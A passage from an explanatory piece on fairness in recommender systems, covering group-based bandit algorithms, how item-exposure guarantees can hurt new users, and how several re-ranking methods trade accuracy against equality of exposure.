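Ling and Ziani also propose two algorithms that share data between combinations of groups. Inner-Outer UCB learns a list for each broad group and shows each person the most promising list from the groups they belong to. Group-Item UCB can mix items from several of those lists. Neither algorithm has a general guarantee, and they construct a case in which the loss per visit never disappears.

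Two simulations show when sharing helps. In the first, based on eight Goodreads book clubs, the researchers assumed that members of several clubs have tastes halfway between those of the clubs. Group-Item UCB had the lowest regret, especially for rare combinations. The second used real average ratings from the site BoardGameGeek, where people who like two themes may not want a mixture of both. Here Intersection-Fitting usually did as well or better, but the comparison favoured personalisation because the researchers had removed games that nearly everyone liked. Neither simulation involved live users.

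Intersection-Fitting's guarantee is relative to the best fixed list for each combination of groups. Visitors in a given combination can still be served worse than under the current system, particularly in the early visits, when the algorithm has little data and must try every item. The platform must also know which groups each visitor belongs to. That is harmless for book clubs, but using sex or race this way would again raise the problem of disparate treatment.

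### When the items need protection too

Many platforms also promise sellers, artists or authors minimum exposure. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* gives the example of recommending niche films to a general audience, which spreads exposure more evenly but makes viewers less satisfied. Some viewers may lose more satisfaction than others, and the newest users are especially at risk.

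Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg explain in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* why guaranteeing exposure to items can hurt new users more than known ones. Suppose half of a site's known users value three papers at 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other half value them at 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. The site has no data on a newcomer, so it uses the average values of 0.55, 0.2 and 0.55. It must also give the second paper some exposure. Showing that paper to a known user loses 80 percent of the utility that person could have had. For a newcomer the loss appears to be only 64 percent, because averaging lowers the estimated value of their best paper. The site therefore tends to show the second paper to newcomers, even though their true loss is also 80 percent.

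They measure the share of the worst-off user's utility lost because the platform has the newcomers' preferences wrong. In their model, this share can be kept to at most half without exposure guarantees, but it can come arbitrarily close to the whole with the strictest guarantees. This happens even though the platform aims to help the worst-off user, because its estimates don't show how badly off the newcomers are.

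Their experiment did not show this extra harm. They built a recommender for computer science papers and treated a random 10 percent of users as unknown. Those users already fared so badly that, on average, the exposure guarantees did not increase the harm from wrong estimates. The theorem describes a worst case, and a platform would have to measure how close its own newcomers are to it. For users with known preferences, exposure guarantees did little harm until they came close to the strictest possible level. The harm was greater when users had similar tastes.

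In that experiment, the system recommended one paper at a time. Seputis and colleagues confirm that exposure guarantees barely reduce user utility in that case, but find that the loss grows with the length of the list. When the system showed ten items and enforced the strictest guarantee, average user utility fell by 15 to 25 percent, depending on the dataset. A longer list has to include items that each user prefers less, so the losses from each position add up.

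The choice of method also matters. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) compares three ways of re-ranking music recommendations to spread exposure. With one standard recommender, they had these effects:

| Re-ranking method | Ranking accuracy (NDCG) | Equality of exposure (Jain's index) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.245 | 0.042 |
| BC | 0.181 | 0.101 |
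| CM | 0.119 | 0.094 |
| GS | 0.241 | 0.046 |

Both measures have a maximum of 1, and higher is better. CM halved accuracy and spread exposure slightly less evenly than BC by this index, though it did better on some other measures of item fairness. GS barely reduced accuracy and changed little else.

These accuracy figures are averages over users, so a 26 percent loss under BC could mean that everyone lost about a quarter or that some people lost nearly everything. The program Seputis and colleagues use already includes minimum exposure for sellers and minimum revenue for the business. A platform using a similar program could also require that each user group's utility not fall below its baseline level. If no recommendations then satisfy all the limits, the platform cannot deliver the promised exposure without making at least one user group worse off.
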